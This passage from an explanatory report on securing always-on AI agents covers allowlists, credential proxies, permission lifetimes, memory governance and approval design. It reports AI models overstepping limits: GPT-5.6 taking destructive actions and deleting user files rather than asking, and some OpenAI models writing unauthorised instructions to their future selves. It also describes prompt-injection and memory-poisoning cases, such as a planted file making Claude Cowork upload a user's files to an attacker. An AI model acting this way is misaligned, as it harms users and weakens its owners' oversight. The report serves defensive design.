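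NVIDIA built similar limits into NemoClaw, its hardened distribution of OpenClaw. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026) explains that NemoClaw's sandbox software, OpenShell, blocks unlisted addresses, confines file changes to two folders and sends model requests to the provider the owner has chosen. When the agent tries to reach an unlisted address, OpenShell asks the operator for approval. Nobody will answer at 3 a.m., so the owner needs to list the necessary addresses in advance.

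Even a short allowlist can let data out. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its allowlist included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could give the agent an attacker's access key and have it upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went through because its destination was on the allowlist.

Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything the agent can do there. It added a check that passes only requests carrying the session's own access token, so a request with an attacker's key now fails. Approving a file-sharing site or an online forum is therefore risky, because anyone can open an account there and collect what the agent posts.

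Most agents can't avoid sending data to the model provider, because the harness sends it whatever the model reads. NVIDIA's *How Do I Make Sure My Claw or Long‑Running Agent Is Secure* (2026) recommends running models locally, which keeps that data in-house. But NVIDIA sells the hardware to run them, and a weaker local model may be easier to manipulate.

Some allowlists also apply only to traffic that programs send through a proxy, an intermediary for network connections. One of OpenClaw's allowlists works this way, so a program running outside the sandbox can bypass it by opening a direct connection. A firewall in the operating system or on the network applies whether or not the program uses the proxy.

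### Credentials the model never sees

Agents often install software packages that strangers wrote. In March 2026, attackers slipped malicious code into Axios, a widely used package, and nobody noticed for hours. At Every, Claudie's software now waits until a release is about a week old before installing it, which would have blocked the bad version of Axios. But a malicious package that gets through can read anything the agent can, including its passwords and access keys.

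A credential proxy keeps keys out of the agent's reach. The agent's program sends its request without a key. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, where it checks the request, adds the key and forwards the request to the service. The response comes back without the key.

An attacker who controls the agent can still make any request the proxy permits, such as deleting email if the key covers it. But the attacker can't take the key and use it from another computer for weeks, as happened at METR. Every points out that misuse through the proxy stays tied to the active session and leaves a record. Claude Cowork follows the same principle by keeping the user's credentials in the computer's own password store and giving the sandbox a limited token for each session. Anthropic can cancel that token without logging the user out.

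### Narrow tools in place of a shell

Many agents have a shell, a tool that runs any command the model writes. A shell is convenient because it can do almost anything, but that also makes its commands hard to check. Every uses a small script to inspect each of Claudie's shell commands and reject any that send email or match a suspicious pattern, such as downloading a program and running it immediately. Every admits that a determined attacker may get around the patterns.

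Four tools would cover the complaints work of the shop's agent: read the new message, find the sender's last repair, list free appointments and save a draft. The agent therefore doesn't need a shell. None of these tools can delete anything, so the harness doesn't have to recognise and block deletion commands.

Narrow tools still need checks on the details of each request. Podala Narasimha describes a tool that sets how many copies of a program run. Going from five copies to six is routine, but going to zero shuts the service down, so the harness has to check the number as well as the tool's name. Where possible, the design also offers a "propose" version of each risky tool, which prepares a change for a person to review. The shop's drafts folder serves the same purpose for email.

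Tools can change after an owner approves them, especially those that run on somebody else's server. Each tool has a description that the model reads for instructions on how to use the tool. Podala Narasimha's gateway stores a digital fingerprint of each description and, if the description changes, suspends the tool until somebody has reviewed it.

### An identity of its own

An agent that logs in as its owner can do everything she can. The company Every gave its agent Claudie separate accounts and shares documents with it selectively, as it would with a new employee. An owner can close a separate account without changing her own passwords, and the records show whether she or the agent made a change.

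When several people share one agent, a junior colleague could ask it for a file that only the director can open. Podala Narasimha's solution is to require that both the agent and the person asking have permission. At Every, software checks who is writing before the model starts and ignores people it doesn't recognise. But Every found that a colleague who continues a conversation that an administrator began may have the administrator's permissions until the process ends.

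OpenClaw's creator is stricter, writing on OpenClaw's blog that each agent should have one trusted person and that people who don't trust each other should have separate agents and credentials. The post responds to *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. The creator objects that the researchers had disabled guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. The objection about guardrails is fair, but the one about the sandbox is weaker because OpenClaw's documentation still listed sandboxing as off by default in August.

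### Logs the agent can't edit

If the agent can change its own logs, an attacker who controls it can erase the evidence. The harness should therefore record each event on a separate system as it happens, using an account that can add entries but not alter them. Podala Narasimha links every request, tool call and approval in a single trail, so an investigator can trace a bad action back to the email that started it.

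Anthropic warns that a successful theft can look like any other authorised request, so even logs that nobody has tampered with may not reveal it. Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine, and they could check events only afterwards, using Anthropic's logs.

Investigators may even spread the attack. When Anthropic's staff posted the malicious prompt from the February exercise in their internal chat, somebody remembered that some of the company's agents read that chat. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

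### How OpenAI combines the layers

OpenAI's *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* lists five elements of the company's internal set-up: trusted services that manage the agents, the sandbox from Codex, its coding tool, automatic review of actions, agent identity, and monitoring. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives more detail about the company's coding agents.

Administrators set the main limits on Codex, and employees can't override them. Codex can run in a read-only mode or in one that lets it change files in approved folders. It can connect to expected addresses, can't connect to banned ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Its web searches use copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored, so a search doesn't send a request to an outside site. Credentials stay in the operating system's secure store. When security software raises an alarm, a separate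 AI agent examines the logs and sends its analysis to the security team.

This is a useful account of the controls a leading developer thinks it needs for its own staff. It gives no figures for how many attacks the controls stopped or how much work they blocked, so readers can't tell which layers contribute most.

### The Kubernetes architecture

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 paper sets out a more complete design for agents that manage programs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. Seven technical layers cover identity, permissions, sandboxes, the network, tools, data and monitoring, and an eighth governs approvals and budgets. The paper includes sample policies and explains how to set up the layers on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services.

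None of it has been tested. Podala Narasimha works through four attacks on paper and uses judgment to fill in a table of which layers should counter which threats. The paper reports no attack success rates, delays or costs, but proposes experiments to measure them. One would add the layers one at a time and measure both successful attacks and completed work. Another would switch off the upper layers to test whether a lower one can stop the harm alone.

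The second experiment looks especially worthwhile because one of the samples has a gap. In the first attack the paper walks through, a malicious log entry contains an instruction for the agent to shut down a company's checkout service. If the gateway fails to block the request, a Kubernetes rule is supposed to. But the sample rule covers only accounts in the agents' own section of the system, and in the reference design the request would come from a tool server's account in a different section. The paper says elsewhere that the rules should also cover tool servers, so the flaw is only in the sample, but anyone who copied it as printed would lack one of the protections described in the walkthrough.

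### Does narrow access defeat the purpose?

People want agents because they can do many things, and restrictions take some of that away. Podala Narasimha accepts that blocking the network breaks tools that look up documentation. OpenClaw's creator says that restricting the software took features away from ordinary users, mostly to counter threats that arise when several people share an agent.

Every first gave its agent Claudie broad access, as the quickest way to learn what it could do, and then reduced that access. Claudie can no longer send email or follow links in the messages it receives. Every describes this as giving up some business value to guard against disaster. Claudie still sorts incoming mail, runs scheduled jobs, writes code and answers staff in Slack, and Every calls it the consulting team's chief of staff.

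That is encouraging, but Every didn't measure what it lost, and it sells advice on using agents. Claudie also works mainly for colleagues, so a ban on outgoing email restricts it less than it would an agent that answers customers. Its access is still wide, including a browser with logged-in accounts where, for some staff, only written instructions stop it from posting or changing settings.

Every advises others to start with full access too. This seems unwise for an agent that reads strangers' email, since an attack can arrive during the trial period as easily as after it. An owner could learn much the same from a copy of her files and a test inbox, as long as the copy is large enough to cause the problems that didn't occur with Yue's small one.

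For many organisations, the alternative to narrow access is no agent at all. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) says that most IT departments ban such agents by default, and Thoughtworks restricted OpenClaw on its own systems. An agent can also get more done within firm boundaries. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent could act freely inside it. A request that takes an owner a few seconds to answer at her desk may hold up the agent until morning if she is asleep.

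Careful design can recover some of what a ban removes. The shop's owner could add a fifth tool that sends one fixed message, "We can see you at" followed by a time from her list of free appointments. The harness would write the message and allow one unconfirmed booking per sender. Strictly, this breaks the Rule of Two, because the agent reads a stranger's email, looks up private records and sends a reply without approval. But the stranger can learn little more than when the shop is free, and at 2:15 a.m. the customer with the failed brakes gets an appointment instead of waiting until 8:20.

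## How long should a permission last?

Narrow tools limit what an agent can do, but not for how long. The bicycle shop's owner might let her agent offer appointments in March, when she has two mechanics, and forget the permission by June, when she has only one. This is a standing permission, which the agent uses in later runs without asking again. Always-on agents depend on such permissions because owners don't want to approve the same email every morning, but each permission reflects what the owner wanted on the day she granted it.

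### Why login sessions fit badly

Most online services control access through login sessions. A person proves who she is, the service issues a token that stands in for her password, and the token works until it expires or she logs out. This suits someone who logs in, does something and leaves, because she is there to judge whether the action still makes sense.

An always-on agent may act months after its owner logged in. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) identifies two problems with using sessions for agents that run periodically: nobody is present to judge the risks when a run starts, and the rules may have changed since the last run. Changing the session length solves neither problem, because a token that lasts an hour makes the 3 a.m. run fail, and one that lasts a year lets the agent keep its access whatever happens in the meantime.

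According to *OpenAI’s Dots explained* in The Indian Express, dots sign in to websites with saved passwords that the model never sees. A dot can therefore log in again whenever a session ends, so a site that logs users out after an hour doesn't limit how long the dot has access.

### When old information acts as permission

Suppose the shop's owner tells her agent to email the day's repair list, with customers' names and phone numbers, to her mechanic, Sam, at 7:30 each morning. Then Sam leaves to work for a competitor. The saved preference still makes him the default recipient, and the agent's mail credential still works. If the agent has condensed months of notes into "Sam handles repairs", that summary may even outweigh a newer email about his departure. Ding and colleagues warn that an old summary can override newer evidence because a search of the agent's memory ranks it higher.

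Better memory software reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT's score for keeping memories up to date rose from 52.2% to 75.1% with a 2026 update. But in one study that Ding and colleagues cite, agents recalled a user's earlier correction and still violated it most of the time.

Their survey proposes six properties for judging any stored item. Applied to the instruction about Sam, they look like this:

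| Property | Question | The instruction about Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What allows it to influence an action? | The owner's request, for as long as Sam works there |
| Scope | Who may use it, and for what? | This agent, for the morning list only |
| Mutability | Can someone revise, replace or lock it? | The owner can put in another name |
| Provenance | Where did it come from? | A message from the owner on March 3 |
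| Recoverability | Can someone trace and reverse what it caused? | Logs can show each email, but nobody can unsend them |
| Actionability | Is it a fact, a preference or a commitment to act? | A commitment to act, so it needs strict checks |

A plain note such as "email the list to Sam" contains almost none of this. The harness can't determine from the note whether the instruction has expired, so it needs a separate record of what the agent may do.

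### AgentBound's standing delegation

AgentBound, the system that Kaul and colleagues propose, separates the owner's long-term grant from the credential the agent uses on a particular day. It works as follows:

1. The owner signs a standing delegation. This identifies the agent and sets the most it may do, how often it runs and when the grant ends.
2. The system stores the delegation but doesn't let the agent act with it directly. Its only use is to create short-term credentials.
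3. Before each cycle of work, the system checks the delegation and fetches the latest version of the owner's rules, which the paper calls a constitution.
4. The system then issues a credential for that cycle only. It has a narrower scope, expires soon and includes a digital fingerprint of the current rules.
5. Before each action, the system consults the credential, the owner's rules and a description of what the action would change at the receiving service. Each can lead to a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict wins.
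6. A signed receipt records the action, the decision and the version of the rules behind it.

A person's approval satisfies a required review but can't extend the agent's credential. An owner therefore can't accidentally give the agent access to her bank by approving an email to Sam.

The short-lived credential limits what a thief can do with it. The check in step 3 lets the owner change a rule once and have it apply from the next cycle, without authorising the agent again. But if Sam leaves and the owner doesn't edit her rules, the system will fetch the same outdated rules every morning.

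AgentBound is a sensible answer to the session problem, but it has no test results yet, so nobody can say how often it would block useful work or miss a bad action. Kaul and colleagues specify a benchmark that would measure how often the system makes the right decision and how many violations it lets through, and would compare the full system with versions that lack some of the checks. They assume that the agent can't act without going through AgentBound, and they exclude prompt injection from the threats it is meant to stop.

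### Withdrawing permission when conditions change

An owner's rules can stay the same after her reasons for trusting the agent disappear. For example, she might let it send emails because it did well in a month of tests, and then the provider replaces the model. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that permission depend on evidence that still applies.

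The central distinction is between valid and applicable evidence. Last month's test report is valid if it is genuine and hasn't expired, but it still isn't applicable if it describes a model the agent no longer uses. The system determines which claims the applicable evidence supports, such as "this agent handles routine orders reliably". The owner's policy then turns those claims into the agent's current permissions, which can shrink or recover but never exceed the maximum she set.

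Each set of permissions has a version number, which goes up whenever the permissions change. An approved action carries the number that was current when the system approved it. If the number has changed by the time the agent tries to act, the system rejects the action and requires a new decision. This matters for an always-on agent because an action can sit in a queue for hours.

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading project and tested six cases against a simulated broker:

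| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent requests an approved type of trade, then two it has no permission for | The first goes through and the system refuses the others |
| A different model replaces the tested one | The agent's permissions shrink |
| The market moves outside the conditions covered by the tests, then returns | The order limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stops, then the permissions recover |
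| Two policies respond to the same market change | The cautious one allows $1,000 and no live trading, while the other allows $5,000 and live trading |
| The dashboard's colour theme changes | Nothing happens |
| The agent tries to use an approval from before its permissions shrank | The system rejects it before it reaches the broker |

In the market case, the agent didn't change and its test results were still valid, but they didn't cover the new conditions. The two policies show that the evidence doesn't determine how much an agent may do, because somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept.

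These tests show that the software follows its rules in situations designed to test them, but not that it prevents losses or works better than a simpler system. Shajari didn't test a real broker, a real queue or any field other than trading. The prototype also has no protection if permissions change just after the final check, while the order is on its way to an outside service.

Another limitation is that the system responds only to changes it can detect and that somebody has linked to a permission. If an owner lists too few changes, a relevant one goes unnoticed. If she lists too many, minor updates keep interrupting the agent. She may also have no way to know that a provider has updated the model behind a hosted agent.

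### Memory as a trust boundary

Both designs keep permissions outside the model's control, but the model still decides how to use them, based partly on its memory. A stranger can exploit this by planting a false memory, an attack known as memory poisoning.

For example, an attacker might send the bicycle shop a single email mentioning that "the owner now refunds any brake repair that fails within a month". The agent saves this as a fact about the shop. Six weeks later a customer complains about her brakes, and the agent loads the note and offers a refund. Her email is harmless, so a filter that looks for malicious text in incoming messages finds nothing.

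The agent's own summaries can hide where a note came from. An email from a stranger is easy to label as untrusted, but after several rounds of summarising it may become one line in a list of shop policies. Ding and colleagues describe a proposal to attach a tamper-proof record of origin to each memory and use it to limit what the memory can influence later. Another design stores the original evidence first and accepts a fact only after checking it against that evidence. The first approach depends on the record of origin being correct from the start, and the second takes more storage and time.

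Memory can also expand an agent's authority without an attacker. Ding and colleagues cite research in which routine interactions gradually made an agent less likely to ask for confirmation and widened the range of actions it would take. If an owner says "yes, fine" to ten small refunds, the agent might save a note that she doesn't need to see refunds. Models can cause the problem too. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that some OpenAI models in training wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries they would later continue from.

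Owners rarely see these notes being written. An audit of 2,050 real memory entries, also cited in the survey, found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking. Reviewing every entry would be tedious, so a more practical protection is a rule that a memory can never grant permission. Shajari separates memory from permission by letting an agent change its own notes and skills, but not the policy, the maximum authority or the record of current permissions.

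Under that rule, the false note about refunds can't unlock a refund tool the agent isn't permitted to use, but it can still make the agent misuse a permission it has. If the owner has allowed refunds up to $50, the note may lead the agent to refund the wrong person. The harness should therefore hold a risky action if the reason for it traces back to a stranger.

### What disconnecting an app leaves behind

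An owner who disconnects an app from a dot only partly withdraws her permission. Search Engine Journal, describing OpenAI's help pages as of September 30, 2026, reports that disconnecting an app stops new access but doesn't erase what the dot has already saved from it.

Suppose the shop's owner connects her accounting software on Monday and disconnects it on Friday. The dot may have saved her suppliers' prices and the names of customers who owe money, even if she never gave it any accounting work, because a dot can save private notes during its background research. As of September 30, she couldn't view or edit individual memories. She could reset the dot, but that would also delete its conversations, other memories and scheduled tasks.

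Ordinary ChatGPT memory gives users more control, including a summary page that they can correct. But to delete a fact, OpenAI tells users to remove it separately from the memory summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps, and says it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Its page on connected apps adds that deleting a memory doesn't disconnect the app it came from, so ChatGPT may still be able to read the same information there.

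Complete deletion is difficult because information spreads. A customer's phone number might start in the accounting software, then turn up in a transcript, a summary, a search index and a draft email. Ding and colleagues describe a method that withdraws everything derived from a deleted item and restores only the parts that pass a new check. The method needs a full record of where each piece of information came from, which ordinary summaries don't keep.

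Deletion also conflicts with tamper-proof security logs, because nobody can remove a customer's details from them. A reasonable compromise is to keep personal details out of the permanent log where possible, store them separately for a fixed period, and never let the agent use the log or the separate store as memory.

Until products let users delete everything that came from one app, it is safest to limit access before connecting it. The owner could export the one report the agent needs and share that instead of connecting the accounting software for a week.

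### More research on storing than on governing

Research has concentrated on helping agents remember. In their June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works by the stages of handling stored information they covered, and a work could count towards more than one.

| Stage | Works that cover it |
|---|---|
| Retrieving information | 269 |
| Writing it | 200 |
| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 |
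| Forgetting it | 66 |
| Rolling back its effects | 27 |

Authority was the least covered of the six properties, appearing in 72 of the 435 works. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information became unreliable, or what resources it required.

The imbalance probably doesn't come from a failure to look for work on governance, since most of the searches targeted that subject. Still, the collection doesn't include every relevant work, and deciding which labels fit a paper takes judgment. Researchers may also have neglected rollback because most of what agents store is disposable. If an agent wrongly guesses someone's favourite coffee, the guess can simply be replaced. Ding and colleagues accept this for trivial information but not for credentials, permissions and commitments, where a mistake can have lasting effects. Attention is also growing, with the share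 of works that covered auditing, forgetting or rollback rising from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

The survey includes a pilot of a test called the Always-On Evaluation Protocol. The test feeds an agent's memory system a series of events, such as a deletion request, a withdrawn permission, a restart or a malicious note. It then checks whether the system did what it should, for example by refusing a task that relies on the withdrawn permission, rather than whether the agent remembers a fact. Separate checks look for leaks, such as a deleted address that is still visible.

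| Memory system | Duties met, out of 15 | Leak checks passed, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program with the rules built in | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Each of three systems that store the full text | 7 | 40 |
| A system that extracts short facts | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0, an open-source memory package | 3 | 36 |

The second row shows why the protocol needs two scores. A system that remembers nothing can't leak anything, but it can't keep track of a withdrawn permission either.

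The three systems that store full text got identical scores, even though they search it in different ways. They could recall that a user had deleted something, but they had no field for the current version of a permission, so no search could find it. The two systems that extract facts did worse because they dropped more of the surrounding detail. In one case, Mem0 brought back a billing address that the user had deleted.

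The pilot is small, covering nine patterns of events and a few longer ones based on realistic tasks. The models that read the memories in the main comparison were much weaker than today's best. The researchers wrote both the test and the reference program, so the program's perfect score shows only that a system can meet all the duties. They also didn't try adding the missing fields to an ordinary memory system, which would show whether the problem is easy to fix. The results support keeping permissions in a structured record, but they are a poor basis for choosing between memory products.

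### One permission over 90 days

The repair list shows how these ideas could fit together. In this example, the shop opens every day and has eight repairs a day. The owner allows one email a day to a current mechanic for 90 days. She lists the mechanics' addresses in her rules rather than naming Sam in the grant.

On days 1 to 40, the system checks her rules at 7:30 and issues a credential that lasts ten minutes. The agent sends Sam the list, and the credential expires.

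Sam leaves at the end of day 40, and the owner takes his address off the list that evening. At 7:30 the next morning, the system finds no mechanic to send to, so it holds the email and notifies her. If she had given the agent an ordinary permission and forgotten about it, Sam would have received 50 more lists by day 90, containing a total of 400 entries about the shop's customers.

A new mechanic, Ana, starts on day 45. The owner adds her address, and the emails resume under the original grant. The owner doesn't have to sign a new one because the grant covers a role, not a person. But this means that anyone who can edit the list of addresses can change who the grant covers, so the agent must not be able to edit it.

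On day 60 the provider updates the model. AgentBound's standing delegation doesn't include the model in its terms, so the new model might inherit the grant. Under Shajari's approach, the owner's tests of the old model no longer apply, and the agent goes back to drafting the email for her to send. The system rejects any list the agent had approval to send but hadn't yet sent, because it carries an old version number. The owner runs the new model on 20 saved mornings, checks the recipients and the details, and on day 62 restores its permission to send.

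The grant ends after day 90. The agent's memory may still contain "Sam gets the repair list", and a later run could try to include him in another email. The address check would block that, but the owner should also delete the note or mark it as out of date.

### How often to ask again

The 90-day example went well because the owner updated her rules the day Sam left. If she had forgotten, only the end of the grant would have stopped the emails. Assuming she notices the problem as soon as the system asks her to renew, the length of the grant makes a large difference:

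| Grant lasts | Renewals during the 90 days | Lists sent to Sam after he left |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 12 | 2 |
| 30 days | 2 | 20 |
| 90 days | 0 | 50 |

Shorter grants limit the damage but require more questions. A simple formula can help to balance the two. Let A be the cost of asking once, p the chance on any day that the permission becomes unwanted, H the daily harm after that, and T the number of days between renewals. An unwanted permission lasts on average for half the interval, so the cost per day is roughly:

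A/T + pHT/2

The combined cost of asking the owner and of harm from unwanted permissions is lowest when the agent asks again every T = √(2A/pH) days, where A is the cost of asking once, p is the chance per day that the permission becomes unwanted, and H is the harm per day once it has. If asking takes two minutes of the owner's time, worth $1, the permission becomes unwanted about once a year, and the harm is $5 a day, the best interval is about 12 days. If the harm is only five cents a day, the best interval is about four months. A permission to read the weather can therefore last far longer than one to send out customers' phone numbers.

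The formula assumes that she reads each question. Ten permissions renewed every 12 days would produce about 300 questions a year. If she stops reading them, frequent renewal adds work without adding much safety.

It is better for software to check whatever it can and leave the rest to the owner. The harness can easily compare a recipient with the staff list every morning. It can also prompt her to review the permission when something relevant changes, such as the model, instead of on a fixed date. A long expiry period then acts as a backup for changes nobody thought to list.

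A permission can also be limited by number of actions. Ding and colleagues describe a proposal that limits how many actions an agent can take after its permission has been withdrawn, however quickly it works. For the repair list, the owner could set both kinds of limit and allow 30 emails or 30 days, whichever comes first. If a fault made the agent send the list every minute, the permission would then run out in half an hour.

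Renewal requests should also arrive early. If the harness first asks on day 90, the owner may be on a plane, and then Ana won't get her list the next morning. If it asks on day 80, the owner has ten days to reply.

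## What should happen when an action needs approval and nobody answers?

A renewal request can go out ten days early, but most approval requests come up in the middle of a run, when the agent finds something that needs doing and lacks the authority to do it. If the owner is asleep, the harness gets no reply. Someone has to decide beforehand what the agent should do in that case, and the right choice depends on the action.

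### Sorting actions before the owner leaves

When nobody answers, the agent's next step should depend mostly on whether the owner can restore the earlier state when she gets back, who or what else the action affects, and how much money, time or goodwill she would lose if it turned out to be wrong. A private note affects nobody else, an email affects its recipient, and a new password affects everything that depends on the account. Podala Narasimha applies a similar principle to agents that manage servers, giving them more or less freedom depending on the environment and the risk of the action.

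The bicycle shop's owner might set these rules:

| Action | Can she undo it? | Who or what it reaches | Cost if wrong | Owner present | Owner away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a permitted file and save a note | Yes | Nobody else | Small | Allow | Allow |
| Draft an email | Yes | Nobody else | Small | Allow | Allow |
| Archive old emails | Yes | Nobody else | Small | Allow | Allow up to 20 an hour |
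| Offer a free appointment in a fixed message | Mostly | One customer | An empty slot | Allow | Allow once per customer |
| Send an email that the model wrote | No | One outsider | A lost customer or leaked data | Hold | Hold |
| Pay a supplier | Rarely | One outsider | The whole payment | Hold | Hold, or ask a deputy |
| Delete files permanently | No | Anyone who needs the files | Possibly irreplaceable | Hold | Forbid |
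| Change a password or an approval rule | With difficulty | Every connected account | Possibly everything | Forbid | Forbid |
| Anything not listed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Hold | Hold |

"Hold" means that the harness keeps the action in a queue until someone with authority approves it. "Forbid" means that the harness refuses the action even if someone approves it. For example, if changing the owner's password is forbidden, she has to change it herself.

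The last two columns are similar because an action that is safe without approval at noon is usually safe at 3 a.m. too. The biggest difference is permanent deletion, which the owner can approve at her desk but not from her phone at midnight. Few files need deleting before morning, and she can't properly judge a list of files she can't open.

A refusal is more useful if it includes what the agent can do instead. In one of Podala Narasimha's sample policies, the server rejects an agent's request to delete a running program and returns an instruction to propose the deletion for review. A person can then approve the change, and anyone who needs to reverse it has a record.

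### Five ways to handle silence

The safest default is to fail closed, which means the harness treats a missing answer, a late answer or a broken connection as a refusal. The same sample policy has a setting that makes the server reject a request if the check itself fails. Failing closed is defensible whenever a delay would do less harm than a mistake, which covers most office work. It can be the wrong choice for an agent that monitors a freezer full of vaccines, because doing nothing may ruin them, so that agent's owner needs a specific rule for emergencies.

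An agent that fails closed should hold the unapproved action and continue with work that doesn't depend on it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how OpenAI's staff use its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 720, or about one in 14, went outside the sandbox and would have needed a person's approval under the manual setting. At that rate, an agent that halted at its first unanswered request would get little done overnight.

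Too many stops also lead people to remove the controls. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustrated users switch Codex to Full Access mode, where the environment enforces no rules. In that mode, GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The model tried to change a setting that points to the user's home folder and wiped the folder instead. OpenAI said this had happened in only a handful of cases and called it an "honest mistake".

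The agent can prepare a draft and wait for approval instead of only refusing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* mentions an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. Drafting is defensible for almost any action, as long as the harness rechecks the facts before the action goes ahead. For example, a drafted reply offering a 9:30 appointment becomes wrong if somebody books the slot before the owner reads it.

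Some jobs include a step the agent can safely take overnight because it is easy to reverse. For example, to move a customer's appointment, the agent can reserve the new slot and keep the old one until the owner agrees. If it cancelled the old one first, the customer could end up with neither. Such a step is defensible if the owner can cancel it for free and nobody will rely on it in the meantime.

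The owner can also name a deputy to answer for her within limits, such as payments of up to $500 to existing suppliers. This makes sense when delay would be harmful and the deputy knows enough to judge the request. The list of deputies belongs in the harness, where the agent can't edit it. Otherwise a stranger could write in claiming to be "the owner's accountant" and approve a payment. The harness should also record refusals, so that the agent can't take a request the owner has rejected to a deputy who doesn't know why she refused.

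The riskiest option is for the agent to announce an action and then proceed unless somebody objects. The owner may never have seen the notice, so her silence isn't evidence that she agrees. Proceeding is defensible if the action is easy to reverse and the owner has plenty of time to object, as when an agent announces on Monday that it will archive last year's newsletters on Friday. It can also be defensible if the owner has already agreed to that kind of action and only wants a chance to stop a particular one.

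Whichever response the owner chooses, the agent may look for a way around it. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 describes the model seeking alternatives and taking destructive actions instead of asking the user. Instructions to be especially persistent made this worse, so "don't stop until it's finished" is a bad instruction for an agent running unattended. The harness should also hold other actions that would achieve the same result. If a card payment is waiting for approval, a bank transfer to the same supplier should wait too.

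### An invoice at 2:10 a.m.

Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. the shop's agent finds an emailed invoice for $400 from a wheel supplier, due at 9:00 that morning, with a $30 fee for late payment. The owner is asleep. She usually reads her summary at 8:00, but some mornings she doesn't look until noon.

The table below shows the cost of each response, valuing people's time at $30 an hour. The owner needs ten minutes to check and pay the invoice from scratch, or one minute if the agent has already matched it to an order and filled in the payment. Her deputy, a bookkeeper, needs five minutes. The supplier's website lets customers request one extra day to pay.

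| What the agent does | Genuine invoice, owner looks at 8:00 | Genuine invoice, owner looks at noon | Fake invoice, owner looks at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to pay and does nothing else | $5.00 | $35.00 | $5.00 |
| Prepares the payment and waits | $0.50 | $30.50 | $0.50 |
| Requests an extra day, prepares the payment and waits | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Asks the bookkeeper at 7:00 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50, or $402.50 if the bookkeeper is fooled |
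| Gives notice and pays at 8:55 unless the owner objects | $0.50 | $0.50 | $400.50 |

On an ordinary morning, preparing the payment and waiting costs 50 cents, and there is no reason to do anything riskier. If an invoice is due in seven hours, the owner will probably be up an hour before the deadline. The harness should therefore compare a deadline with the time she normally answers before treating a request as an emergency. Phoning her at 2:10 would avoid a $30 fee on the few mornings she checks late, but it would mean waking her for every such invoice.

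Requesting an extra day is the best response in the table because it solves the late-morning problem without moving any money. It can also expose a fraud, since a fake invoice won't appear in the shop's account on the supplier's real website. This only works if the agent uses the web address the owner saved, not a link in the email.

If the supplier didn't offer extra time and the owner slept late, the choice between waiting and paying would depend on how often such invoices are fake. Let p be the chance that this one is fake, L the payment and D the late fee. Paying costs less on average when

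p × L < (1 − p) × D

If paying a fake invoice loses L = $400 and paying a real one late costs D = $30, paying without approval is cheaper on average than waiting whenever the probability p that the invoice is fake is below about 7%. If one such invoice in 50 is fake, waiting costs an average of about $29 per invoice in late fees, while paying loses an average of $8.

This argument for paying assumes that p stays the same after the owner adopts the rule. A criminal who discovers that the shop pays unanswered invoices can send one every night at 2 a.m. with a 9 a.m. deadline. The threshold also falls as the invoice grows. For a $4,000 invoice with the same late fee, paying makes sense only if p is below about 0.7%.

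The owner can keep p low by allowing payment after notice only if the supplier is on her list, its bank details match earlier payments and the amount matches an order she placed. This rule is then a standing permission with a chance to object, so she should give it a spending cap and an expiry date. ChatGPT Wallet and Muse don't yet offer this.

### What a sound remote approval contains

If the owner does answer, perhaps from her phone on a train, she needs to know exactly what she is approving. The harness also needs to know that the answer came from her and applies to this action. A remote approval could work like this:

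1. The harness freezes the request, including the payee, the amount and the text of any message, and calculates a digital fingerprint, a code that changes if any detail does.
2. Ordinary code writes the question from those details and states the effects. "Pay the wheel supplier $400 from the business account; you may not get this back" is much clearer than "Finish processing invoices?"
3. The question goes to an app that the agent can't control, and the owner unlocks the app with a check such as Face ID.
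4. Her approval contains the fingerprint, a number that works only once and an expiry time.
5. Just before acting, the harness calculates the fingerprint again. If it matches, and the approval is unused and still in date, the harness marks the approval as used and carries out the action. Otherwise it asks again.

The separate app matters because of prompt injection. If the owner approved payments by replying to an email, and the agent could send email from her account, a malicious message might get the agent to write the reply itself. A chat window has the same weakness if the agent can post in it under her name.

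The fingerprint and the one-time number prevent the agent from using an approval for anything beyond what was approved. If she approves $400 and the amount changes to $440, the fingerprints no longer match. If the connection drops and the agent tries to pay again, the harness finds that the approval has already been used. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* similarly advises owners to approve the exact wording and recipients, and not to let one approval cover the next action. The harness should enforce both rules.

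The right expiry time depends on how quickly the facts change. An approval to buy concert tickets might last ten minutes, and one to send a routine reply might last a day. When an approval expires, the agent should ask the owner again and mark anything that has changed since the first request.

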